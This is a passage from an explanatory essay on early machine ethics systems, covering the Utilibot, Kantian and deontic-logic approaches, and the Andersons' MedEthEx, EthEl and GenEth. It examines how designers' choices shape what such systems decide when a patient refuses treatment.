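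The machine's choice depends on how the daughter's feelings are weighed against the patient's. If one point of her feeling is worth k points of the patient's, accepting the refusal scores 2 - 3k and trying again scores -2 + 2k. The two scores are equal when k is 0.8. The machine accepts the refusal if k is lower and tries again if k is higher, as in the table, where k is 1. k cannot be found by better arithmetic, and asking both people to fill in the form themselves would not help, because their answers would use the same scales that need comparing.

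Utilitarianism counts everyone equally in the sense that a given amount of pleasure matters equally whoever feels it. This does not fix k at 1, because somebody must first judge that two people's amounts are the same. In Jeremy, the builders made that judgement in advance by giving everyone the same five steps, and the user makes it again with each entry. Setting k at 1 may be a sensible convention, like giving each person one vote, but people need to agree to it.

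### The Utilibot

One way around the problem is to measure something that instruments can read. The papers from the first machine ethics symposium (AAAI, 2005) include a plan for a household robot that would do this, as well as Anderson, Anderson and Armen's account of implementing two ethical theories. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a robot that would mop floors, make tea and wipe kitchen counters while choosing whatever best protected its owner's well-being. He defined well-being, at least at first, as healthy physical functioning.

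The robot would make its decisions in four stages:

1. One network of probabilities estimates the owner's state of health from a medical questionnaire and a wearable monitor that reports heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen.
2. Another estimates the dangers in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor.
3. A decision network adds the actions open to the robot and a score for each possible outcome.
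4. A planner looks for the course of action with the highest expected score over a series of steps, not just the next one.

Before it starts to mop, the robot might therefore ask whether anyone will be going into the kitchen in the next 20 minutes. If it recognised the signs of a stroke, it would call the emergency services and send them the owner's readings.

The scores run from -1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. Cloos argued that this scale was not arbitrary because the optimal values are the same for all humans. That is a reasonable defence of the top of the scale, but it gives a designer no way to space the points in between. He suggested, as an example, that a temperature of 104°F (40°C) might score -800. A machine that maximises expected scores would then treat a certain high fever as exactly as bad as a 90 per cent chance of death and a 10 per cent chance of perfect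 health, which hardly anyone with a fever would accept. Cloos wanted specialists and published statistics to supply the probabilities, but specialists in heart disease have no special authority to decide how bad a fever is compared with dying.

The first version would look after only one person, so it would also avoid comparing people. A second version would measure pleasure and pain in Bentham's sense, partly through another questionnaire. Only the third would include a second person, and for that Cloos turned to game theory, the mathematics of how several parties' choices affect one another. Game theory can predict how two people will respond to each other, but it does not show whose happiness is greater.

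If the owner refused treatment, the first Utilibot would have no way to record the wish to be left alone. It would count the refusal only through its likely effect on measurements such as pulse and temperature, and would favour trying again to persuade the owner unless arguing raised their blood pressure. By relying on objective measurements, Cloos would have built in a doctor's idea of what is good for a person, and perhaps a narrow one.

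### Where do the consequences stop?

An action affects more and more people for as long as the world lasts. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser objected in 2000, in Cloos's paraphrase, that it is impossible to calculate all the consequences of all the actions for everyone affected for all time. Another objection is that utilitarianism requires whichever action turns out best, which nobody can know beforehand.

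Cloos answered that both objections confuse a standard with a method. Most utilitarians use the principle to define which action is right, and do not insist that people apply it directly to every decision. A robot can therefore use a separate method, such as multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. This removes the need for the machine to know the future, but leaves open how far ahead it should look and whom it should include.

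The recommendation in the medicine case depends heavily on that cut-off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trying again has a one in ten chance of persuading the patient, and that treatment would bring a year of slightly more pleasant days, each scoring 1. That adds 1 × 365 × 0.1 = 36.5 to the score for trying again, and leaving out the daughter or doubling the patient's displeasure would no longer change the recommendation. If the program counts only the first five days, the same benefit adds 0.5, and either change reverses the recommendation as before. Because an unwelcome conversation is soon over and better health may last for years, a later cut-off will usually favour pressing the patient, but the person who sets it might regard it as a technical matter of computing time.

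Della Foresta accepted that machines would need short cuts, and suggested that they might give more weight to their immediate surroundings and heavily discount effects in the distant future. People do something similar and are still reasonably consistent. But a machine that favours those nearby loses the impartiality between people that was supposed to be one of its main advantages, and the people it discounts had no part in choosing the short cut.

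### Why the Andersons moved on

The Andersons dropped hedonistic act utilitarianism because it conflicted with ethicists' intuitions, not because of computing limits. Anderson and colleagues set four requirements for a good theory of right action. It should never call the same action both right and wrong, it should give an answer in every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism met the first two and could be made to meet the third. It failed the fourth because one could construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. John Stuart Mill had tried to show that justice is part of utility, but they reported that ethicists generally still believed the theory could allow violations of individual rights.

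Susan Leigh Anderson considered keeping Jeremy as a demonstration without claiming that its theory was true, but thought this worthwhile only as practice in programming ethics. She argued that the people building such machines must sooner or later decide that some theory, or at least some approach to theory, is correct. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson later added that a theory concerned only with future consequences cannot explain what people deserve, since that depends on what they have done. They preferred Ross's theory of several duties, and their next programs learned from ethicists' verdicts how to settle conflicts between duties.

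Under the fourth requirement, the Andersons kept the ethicists' intuitions when these disagreed with Bentham's theory. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, by contrast, argues that the need to state ethics formally should make people give up many of the intuitions that prevent them from forming a coherent system. It adds that when somebody else has to make the decisions, people are less inclined to reject a system merely because it is uncomfortable to apply. That may be true of the machine's owner, but the patient who has refused treatment has a different reason to object, because the decision is about their own care.

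The Andersons kept one part of Jeremy. When they judged how strongly an action satisfied or violated a duty, they still combined its intensity, its duration and how many people it affected into a single number.

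## Can a Kantian or logic-based machine leave the moral content to others?

Asimov's laws need somebody to define harm, and a utilitarian machine needs somebody to put numbers on feelings. Some researchers hoped to avoid both tasks by giving the machine only a way of reasoning and letting the moral content come from elsewhere. Two papers that AAAI published from its 2005 symposium took this approach. In one, Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, considered a machine that applies Kant's test of consistency to any rule of action. In the other, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer in New York State, proposed to control robots with a formal logic of obligation.

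### Powers's consistency test

A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Kant's test is easy to confuse with the golden rule. Olson (2026) explains in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that the agent asks whether she can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on her maxim, not whether she would like everyone to act as she does.

Nothing in the test mentions lying, killing or medicine, and this made it attractive for machines. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, described a machine that would test the maxim of a proposed action for consistency and then place the action in one of three categories. The procedure has four steps:

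1. State the maxim of the action.
2. Universalise it, so that it applies to everyone with the same purpose.
3. Check whether the universal version contradicts itself, or contradicts the maxims and rules the machine has already accepted.
4. Classify the action. It is forbidden if its maxim leads to a contradiction, obligatory if the maxim of leaving it undone does, and permissible if neither does.

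Powers saw that the test might be vacuous because, on its own, it may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. "I will press every patient who refuses, and press none of them" would fail, but nobody acts on such a maxim. He therefore considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. A maxim could then fail by contradicting one of these additions, so they also supply much of the moral content that the test lacked on its own.

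A year later Powers, in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, compared three views of how the test could work. The simplest is mere consistency, in which the machine deduces actions directly from facts. On the second view, the machine uses commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, it might conclude that it should accept a patient's refusal, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the patient is delirious. The third view, which Powers called coherency, treats moral deliberation like belief revision, in which a reasoner who discovers a conflict works out which belief to give up.

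### One conversation, three maxims

Suppose a machine is about to raise the treatment again with the patient who has refused it. Its maxim might be "I will explain the risks once more, to make sure the patient has understood them". Explanations would still work if every health worker did this, so the action is permissible.

Someone else might describe the same conversation as "I will carry on until the patient says yes, to obtain consent". If everyone did that, a yes would show only that the patient was tired of saying no. Nobody could obtain real consent this way, so the action is forbidden under this description.

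A third person might word the alternative, accepting the refusal, as "I will leave a seriously ill person without help, to save myself trouble". If everyone acted on that maxim, no one could count on help when they needed it. If the machine classifies this as a contradiction, it forbids leaving the patient alone and requires trying again. The patient's condition and the words spoken at the bedside could be the same in all three versions.

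Olson's Kantian program assumes that somebody has already worded the maxim properly, which he concedes is a serious limitation. Murder might pass the test if somebody described it to the machine as "destroying a collection of cells". Olson reports that the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill doubt that anyone can choose the right description without moral judgement.

The order in which the machine accepts maxims also matters, at least if it never gives one up. Each of these two is consistent by itself:

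- A: When a treatment would prevent serious harm, I try again to persuade the patient.
- B: When a competent adult refuses treatment, I do not try again.

Maxims A and B conflict once the machine also knows that some competent adults refuse treatments that would prevent serious harm. A machine that accepted A first would reject B and press the patient, while one that accepted B first would reject A and leave the patient alone. Both machines would have the same test and the same facts, and the difference between them might come from the order in which a programmer wrote the lines in a file. The first maxim passes the test most easily, since there is nothing on the list for it to contradict.

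Powers's third view would reduce this problem, because the machine could go back and drop A. But it would then need a ranking of its maxims to decide which one to drop. Ross had given no formula for ranking duties, so whoever supplied the ranking would decide what happens to the patient.

### What counts as a contradiction?

Kant's readers also disagree about what kind of contradiction the test should look for, so a programmer has to take sides. Olson sets out three readings:

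- On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable. If everyone made false promises there would be no practice of promising, and so no false promises either. This reading has trouble with murder, because people can kill one another without any shared practice.
- On the teleological reading, the universal practice conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature, such as happiness.
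- On the practical reading, the action no longer achieves its purpose. A candidate who kills a rival for a job would, in a world where everyone did so, be at risk of dying for the same job.

Later programs have used the practical reading. According to Olson, Singh's program of 2022 combined it with an existing logic of obligation and tested the theory in Isabelle, a piece of software for constructing and checking proofs. Olson's own logic adds an explicit treatment of causes and purposes. He demonstrates it with Karli, who needs money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, though she has no intention of doing so. The proof uses three background facts:

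1. At least one other person wants money to travel.
2. A promise brings in the money only if the person who hears it believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes them falsely.

If everyone who wants travel money lies to get it, then at least one other person lies (first fact). Nobody then believes promises (third fact), so Karli's promise will not bring her the money (second fact). But in acting on her maxim, Karli assumes that the promise will bring her the money. She is therefore committed to a contradiction, and the maxim is forbidden.

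None of these facts is about right or wrong, and Olson claims that the logic needs no built-in moral intuition as long as it has enough background knowledge of this kind. The third fact is too strong, though, because people make false promises every day and others still believe promises. Olson acknowledges the problem, which he credits to Powers, and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most". If people believe promises as long as most are sincere, the verdict on Karli depends on how many others want travel money, which someone will have to estimate.

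His medical example is more troubling. A surgeon cuts into a willing patient to save her life. Cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did the same, so the maxim passes, and nobody has to write an exception for surgery into a rule against harm. This is an advantage over a bare rule. But suppose the patient has refused. Under the practical reading, the only test is whether the action achieves its purpose, and the operation would still save her life. Unless somebody adds the fact that people would stay away from hospitals if all surgeons ignored refusals, the machine could permit surgery on a competent adult against her will, which many people would expect a Kantian machine to forbid.

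Hooker and Kim (2018) made a bolder claim for the Kantian approach in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They derived ethical principles from the formal properties that an agent's reasons must have to be coherent. They said this avoided the conflicting intuitions that a system like the Andersons' must handle, and better explained when to respect a person's autonomy. If they are right, nobody needs to ask a panel of ethicists which verdicts are correct. But the machine would still have to recognise whose autonomy is at stake and when someone has lost it. A patient with early dementia may be competent to refuse a blood test but not an operation, and coherent reasons alone do not determine where her competence ends.

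A machine could also follow Kant's theory of law instead of his ethics. *Rightful Machines* starts from his principle that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. An earlier thesis of the same title argues that the law must conform to justice and not to the "partial ethical preferences of one group or another". Such a machine could probably talk to the patient again but not treat her by force. It would also be unusually clear who has authority, since public law would decide disputed cases. But people disagree about which laws are just, and the patient may live under one that gives doctors more power than she would accept.

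### Would Kant allow anyone to build it?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected that machine ethicists never asked whether they should put a moral theory into a machine, though they often asked whether they could. He wanted a theory that engineers could implement and whose principles would allow them to create the machine. He concluded that Kant's theory fails the second condition.

Kant held that a moral agent is rational and free, and that nobody may treat such a being merely as a means. But the researchers wanted machines that would serve human purposes and behave perfectly. If they built a rational and free machine for those ends, they would be treating it merely as a means and denying it the freedom to act otherwise. If the machine were not rational and free, it would not be a Kantian moral agent. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* similarly argues that a genuinely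 moral robot would have to be capable of immoral behaviour, because for Kant the moral law appears as an "ought" only to an agent who could break it. The paper concludes that people cannot morally want such robots, and should want only ones that simulate moral behaviour.

The best reply to Tonkens is to accept that the machine is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. In the version of his paper in the Andersons' anthology, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), Powers asked only whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and remarked that a great many humans may do no better. A program that sorts maxims into three categories has no freedom for its makers to violate. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argued that Kantians may even prevent robots from achieving moral personality, provided that their intention is consistent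 with respect for human life and its rational nature.

This is a good answer for any machine that researchers of the period could have built, but it means that the machine's verdicts can have no more authority than the people who worded its maxims and supplied its facts. Kant held that the moral law binds rational beings because they give it to themselves, and a simulacrum does not give itself a law.

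### Proving that a robot will behave

The Rensselaer group accepted from the start that people would supply the moral content. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, wrote that they "express no preferences over ethical theories" and wanted their technology to support other people's preferences. Overseers could combine theories, perhaps using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

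They worked with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Ordinary logic deals with what is true. Deontic logic adds an operator, O, so that O(p) means "it ought to be the case that p". An action is forbidden if it ought not to happen, and permissible if it is not forbidden. The standard version includes two principles that matter here:

- If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
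- If it ought to be that p, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-p.

The overseers first choose an ethical code, usually in English, and engineers translate it into the logic. They add general truths about things like time and events, and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The aim is to prove that the robot takes only permissible actions and performs every obligatory action open to it, subject to ties and conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still go wrong in the next case.

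A code with a single rule is enough to show how such a proof works. Ann is the patient.

1. For every person x, if x is a competent adult and refuses treatment, then O(the machine does not press x). This is the code.
2. Ann is a competent adult and refuses treatment. These are the facts.
3. If Ann is a competent adult and refuses treatment, then O(the machine does not press Ann). This follows from line 1 when Ann takes the place of x.
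4. O(the machine does not press Ann). This follows from lines 2 and 3.

Pressing Ann is therefore forbidden, and a robot with the first property will not do it. Anyone can check the four lines of the proof. But if the overseers delete the word "not" from the rule, the same steps prove that the robot ought to press her, so the proof guarantees only that the robot follows the code, whether or not the code is good.

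Bringsjord and colleagues gave a larger example, set in a hospital in 2020, with a logic that can also express what a particular agent ought to bring about. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to provide organs for five people who will otherwise die. Another looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay a very costly drug to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

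- A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to switch off the life support.
- An extended harsh code also obliges the second robot to delay the drug.
- A kinder code obliges the second robot not to delay the drug.
- An extended kinder code also obliges the first robot to keep the life support on.

The group graded the four possible outcomes. In the best, both patients receive care, and in the worst, one dies and the other goes without the drug. One can then prove that only the extended kinder code guarantees the best outcome.

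The grades largely determined this result. They covered what happens to the two patients but left out the five people who need organs. Someone who accepted the extended harsh code could have graded its outcome as best, and the same search would then have selected that code. The group had good reason for its grades, since hardly anyone wants a hospital that kills patients for their organs. But it is difficult to rank such outcomes while remaining neutral between moral theories, and the group openly hoped that the overseers would require the extended kinder code.

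### A robot that obeys divine commands

Bringsjord and colleagues had listed divine command theory among the codes a robot might follow. Under this theory, an action is obligatory because God commands it. Bringsjord and Taylor took up this option in a 2012 paper on a divine-command approach to robot ethics.

A small change to the proof about Ann shows how a religious code fits the method. The overseers replace the rule in line 1 with "if God commands that p, then O(p)" and a list of commands. If the list includes a command not to press a competent adult who has refused treatment, the machine reaches the same verdict as before. If it instead includes a command to preserve life by every means of persuasion, the machine has to press Ann.

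So the method can encode moral views that many of its users would reject, and to that extent the claim of neutrality is correct. But the logic doesn't help compile the list. Someone has to choose the texts, interpret them and decide whether commands once given to people also apply to a robot. Members of one religion often disagree about these choices, and Ann may belong to another religion or to none.

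### How neutral is the method?

The logic itself rules out some moral views. Under the second principle of standard deontic logic, two contrary things can never both be obligatory. Philosophers who believe in tragic dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever they choose, could not state their view in this system. Conflicts also cause a practical problem. If a code implies both that the machine ought to press Ann and that it ought not to, it contradicts itself, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Whoever writes the code therefore has to remove all such conflicts, which means deciding the hard cases before any patient arrives.

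Bringsjord and colleagues discussed a well-known difficulty of this sort, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Their version has four statements:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. He does not perform it.

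The first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic therefore produces a contradiction from a situation that could easily arise in a hospital. Other logics avoid the contradiction, and the group was working on them. An engineer who chooses one is also choosing an account of what people should do after they or their colleagues have failed in a duty.

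The method also favours moralities that people can write down as rules. Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that it cannot work if nobody can formulate a code, and they strongly recommended against using robots in life-or-death situations where experts cannot state the governing principles clearly. This is a sensible safety policy, but it is less fair to virtue ethics, whose supporters may think that a good nurse recognises when to stop pressing a patient without being able to state a rule.

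A good deal of moral judgement can also enter through the vocabulary. Bringsjord and colleagues called the list of basic non-moral concepts an "ethics-free ontology", with examples including "patient" and "medication". The rule about Ann also needs "competent adult", and doctors, relatives and judges may disagree about whether she is one. Recognising such a person through sensors is a further problem, as recognising civilians was for Arkin's governor. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would not solve it.

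As with Jeremy, somebody also has to list the actions the machine may consider. When the machine cannot reach a verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues would have it stop and consult its human overseers. Stopping is usually cautious, but it can do harm. If the robot with the costly drug waited for a decision, its patient would spend that time in pain, which is the harm the extended kinder code was supposed to prevent.

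Finally, somebody pays for the machine and appoints the people who choose its code. The US Air Force's research laboratory supported the 2006 work, and the US Navy later funded a project on robots with morals in which Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute took part. According to Rensselaer's account, the project's leader, Matthias Scheutz, described moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, apply and discuss the laws and conventions on which humans tend to agree. That definition gives agreement a kind of authority that a prophet or a dissenter would dispute. A client who wanted rules of engagement instead of hospital rules could use the same method, just as a hospital could enter whichever code it preferred. The funding is no evidence that either service dictated the content of a code, however, and the hospital example has nothing military about it. In the 2020 example, the overseers choose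 the code without involving either of the two patients.

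## What happens when a machine learns from ethicists?

Bringsjord and his colleagues needed somebody to settle every conflict in a moral code before their robot met a patient. The Andersons thought ethicists could often tell which duty should take priority in a particular case, even when nobody had stated a general rule. They therefore built programs that take ethicists' verdicts on a few cases and infer a rule that fits them.

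They started from Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties:

- Fidelity: keep your promises and agreements.
- Reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done.
- Gratitude: return favours.
- Justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights.
- Beneficence: bring about as much good as you can.
- Nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as you can.
- Self-improvement: develop your own talents and abilities.

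Their first program of this kind, W.D., has Ross's initials and used all seven of his duties. The Andersons presented it in 2005 alongside Jeremy. The difficulty was that Ross told people to rely on intuition when two duties conflict. Anderson and Anderson gave the example of someone who has promised to clean his parents' gutters today when a friend whose car has broken down rings and reminds him that he owes her a favour. He has a duty of fidelity to his parents and a duty of gratitude to his friend. If he hates ladders, he will probably find gratitude more pressing. Anderson and colleagues objected to Ross's advice because it allows people to rationalise whatever they already wanted to do.

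The Andersons took their remedy from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. One starts with confident judgements about particular cases, generalises from them to principles, tests the principles on new cases and revises them where they fail. In the Andersons' version, a machine did the generalising.

### Turning a refusal into numbers

The Andersons tried this first in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers in the medicine case. They replaced Ross's list with the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a 1979 textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Three of the four are Ross's beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, and the fourth is respect for the patient's autonomy. The Andersons left justice out of this dilemma, so three duties remained.

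Each of the two possible actions gets a score for each duty, on a scale from -2 to 2:

- For nonmaleficence, 2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, and -2 means that it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented.
- For beneficence, 2 means that the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and -2 means that the other action would have done so.
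- For autonomy, accepting the refusal scores 2 if the health worker believes that the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if not. Trying again always scores -1.

A patient's decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the illness and the likely results of refusing treatment, and is sufficiently free of outside and inner constraints. Outside constraints include pressure from other people and lack of money. Inner constraints include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that will probably change.

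Two levels of autonomy, three levels of preventable harm (none, some or severe) and three levels of benefit make 18 possible cases. The Andersons trained the program on four of them. The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Training case | Accept | Try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. | -2, -2, 2 | 2, 2, -1 | Accept |
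| 2. A patient refuses a drug that could only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe. | 0, -1, 1 | 0, 1, -1 | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. | -1, -1, 1 | 1, 1, -1 | Try again |
| 4. A patient with a large harmless growth on his face refuses safe surgery, because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks he is depressed. | 0, -2, 1 | 0, 2, -1 | Try again |

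### How the program finds a rule

MedEthEx compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. In the first case, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives -4, -4, 3. Accepting is four points worse on both harm and benefit and three points better on autonomy. The ethicists still prefer it, so this is a positive example, meaning that the first action is better than the second. Swapping the two actions gives 4, 4, -3, which is a negative example. The four cases and their reversals make eight examples.

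The program learns from them by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The search goes like this:

1. It starts with a rule so general that every action counts as better than every other. This covers all the positive examples, but all the negative ones too.
2. It tightens the rule by raising the minimum difference required for one or more duties, until the rule no longer covers any negative example.
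3. If the tighter rule has lost a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.
4. It stops when every positive example satisfies at least one clause and no negative example satisfies any.

MedEthEx ended with four clauses. One action is better than another if the differences in its favour satisfy any of these:

1. Autonomy is at least 3.
2. Nonmaleficence is at least -1, beneficence at least -3 and autonomy at least -1.
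3. Nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least -2.
4. Beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least -2.

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise, the worker should accept it.

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues decided that weights could not express how the duties were related, and two of the training cases show why. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In case 1, accepting gets the higher total only if 3a is greater than 4(n + b). In case 3, trying again gets the higher total only if n + b is greater than a. But the second condition implies that 4(n + b) is greater than 3a, which contradicts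 the first.

The contradiction depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2, only one point more than accepting a confused one. If it scored 7, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the Andersons' answers in all 18 cases. The apparent finding about how duties are related is therefore partly a result of the numbers the designers chose to describe them.

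### The same patient with a different score

Anderson and Anderson worked through a milder version of the first case. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and understands the consequences, but severe complications are unlikely. Accepting the refusal scores -1, -1, 2, and trying again to persuade the patient scores 1, 1, -1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives -2, -2, 3, so the first clause applies and the machine recommends accepting the refusal.

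If the health worker instead regards the patient's belief as an irrational fear, accepting scores 1 for autonomy. The differences in favour of accepting become -2, -2, 2, which satisfy none of the clauses. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2, -2, which satisfy the third clause, so the machine recommends trying again. The illness, the drug and the patient's words are the same as before, and only the health worker's opinion of the patient's reasons has changed.

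MedEthEx gives the health worker some help with this judgement. The health worker answers questions about the case, and the interface converts the answers into scores using guidance from ethicists, so nobody has to choose a number directly. But the answers still come from the health worker, just as Jeremy's estimates came from its user. The score in the fourth training case depended on the doctor's conviction that the man was depressed. A surgeon who wanted to operate might see little difference between that man and one who had accepted his appearance.

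The scale also treats every attempt at persuasion alike, so the fifth argument in a week would score -1 for autonomy, the same as a single gentle question.

### What do 14 correct answers measure?

After training on four cases, the program gave the correct answer in all 14 others. Anderson and Anderson presented the learned principle as one that ethicists had implied in their judgements but never stated, and as evidence that machines could help to discover useful principles. Most of the 14 answers follow almost immediately from the training, however, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds.

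Training case 1 is the hardest possible case for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, since the patient stands to lose his life. If accepting is right there, it is also right in the eight other cases where the refusal is fully autonomous and less is at stake. Anderson and colleagues called this a commonsense inference. The same reasoning settles four more cases, for a total of 12 of the 14. The program had to go beyond this reasoning in only two cases, where the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm but bring no further benefit.

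A much cruder rule does nearly as well. A health worker who accepts every fully autonomous refusal and challenges every other one will match the Andersons' answer in 13 of the 14 cases. The one exception is a case where the treatment would neither prevent harm nor improve the patient's life, and few health workers would recommend such a treatment.

The Andersons also thought that the learned principle supported Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. The evidence for this is thin too, because a rule that treats harm and lost benefit as equally important also fits all four training cases. That rule counts some harm or some lost benefit as 1 and the severe version of either as 2, and a refusal that is not fully autonomous is challenged whenever the total is at least 2. It disagrees with the learned principle in only one of the 18 cases, where accepting the refusal would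 lead to some harm and no lost benefit. The program produced "try again" there because it was designed to favor clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, and the ethicists happened to give the same answer.

The result shows that the verdicts were consistent enough to fit a short, readable rule, which is often not true of people's verdicts on moral cases. But the program was tested against answers from the same source as its training, so a perfect score could not show whether other people would have answered differently.

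### Whose answers were they?

Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist had the final say over which answers counted as correct in MedEthEx. The Andersons abstracted the correct answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases, which takes up ten pages of their 1989 book on making decisions for other people. Anderson and colleagues also relied on the project's ethicist, whose views they described as reflecting a general consensus. They assumed at this stage that other bioethicists would agree.

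Much of the morality was already in place before anyone supplied an answer. When the Andersons adopted the biomedical principles and kept three of them, they settled several questions:

- Only the patient's interests count. The daughter's distress, which could decide the matter in the utilitarian calculation, has no score here.
- Promises do not count. If the patient had promised his wife to accept treatment, Ross's duty of fidelity would apply, but MedEthEx has no entry for it.
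- Fairness to other patients does not count either, because justice was the principle they left out. They hoped to add it later and see whether bioethicists agreed about it.
- Allowing an illness to take its course counts as a violation of nonmaleficence. Some doctors would distinguish sharply between harming a patient and respecting a refusal that leads to harm.

Anderson and colleagues noted that the inclusion of autonomy on the list reflected a recent move away from paternalism in medicine. If they had given the program only the duties to prevent harm and do good, it could not have learned to accept the refusal in case 1, because both duties favour trying again.

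The Andersons had sensible reasons for starting their experiment with biomedical ethics. Its four duties were easier to manage than seven, one of the team had a background in the field, and they believed that its specialists agreed more than those in other areas of applied ethics. But none of this gives a patient who rejects one of the four duties a reason to accept the machine's advice.

### EthEl acts on the rule

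MedEthEx leaves the final decision to a health worker. EthEl, a system for the care of older people, applies the same learned principle and then acts by itself. It decides when to remind a patient to take medication and, if the patient refuses, whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the number of hours before that harm would occur, the greatest benefit of the drug and how long that benefit would take to disappear. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding or notifying and lowers the scores for doing neither, and it acts once the principle favours acting. A patient who skips a vitamin might therefore hear nothing more about it, while one who skips a heart drug would get a reminder and then perhaps a call from the doctor.

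Anderson and Anderson treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again in the original dilemma. The comparison is questionable because Buchanan and Brock's answers concerned persuasion. A health worker who tries again talks to the patient, whereas EthEl reports the refusal to somebody else, and a patient might well object more to that.

The overseer's entries don't include the patient's reason for refusing. Under the learned principle, a fully autonomous refusal never justifies a challenge, no matter how much harm may follow. EthEl can therefore notify someone only if it treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous. An older person with a considered objection to a drug would have no way to tell the machine about it.

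### GenEth asks ethicists for the duties as well

The Andersons themselves had fixed the duties and the scale in these programs. Anderson and Anderson (2014) then described GenEth, a system that starts with neither and builds both through dialogue with an ethicist.

The ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions and then enters example cases. For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features, estimates how strongly each is present and marks the better action. The program infers the duties from these entries. If the better action has more of a feature, the program adds a duty to maximise it, and if it has less, a duty to minimise it. The program then searches for a rule as MedEthEx does.

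GenEth can also detect contradictions. Suppose two patients refuse a vaccine and their cases have identical scores, but the ethicist accepts one refusal and challenges the other. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a way that the scores do not record. The ethicist might then add a feature, such as the risk of infecting a frail relative, or widen the scale to separate a moderate risk from a serious one. This is an improvement on MedEthEx, which could never have taken the daughter into account.

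The main example in the 2014 paper was a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist entered six cases. For instance, the car should leave control with a driver who is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, but take over from one who is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason. The program learned a rule with five clauses from these cases. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever the other duties require. Under another, it is better if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people.

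These two clauses can conflict. Suppose a driver crosses into the next lane to avoid a child, in a car that would steer back if it took control. Taking control is better under the first clause, but leaving the driver in control is better under the second. The rule is therefore consistent with all six training cases but gives contradictory answers in a seventh. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that a rule learned from so few cases could not cover everything such a car might meet, and they expected more cases to refine it. An ethicist could add the case of the child, but only after someone had thought of it.

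GenEth makes it easier to find out whose judgement is in the machine, because each clause of a rule can be traced to the cases that produced it and to where those cases came from. A driver who objected to a decision could in principle find the verdict behind it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Later surveys have classified the Andersons' systems as either bottom-up or hybrid, and both labels are defensible. The systems learn the rule for settling conflicts between duties from examples, which is a bottom-up method. But the idea that morality consists of several duties comes from Ross, and in MedEthEx the particular duties came from a textbook, so the learning started from a theory. GenEth is closer to the bottom-up end because its duties come from the cases, but it still depends on an ethicist being able to describe any action by a list of duties and a number for each.

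### From ordinary people to ethicists

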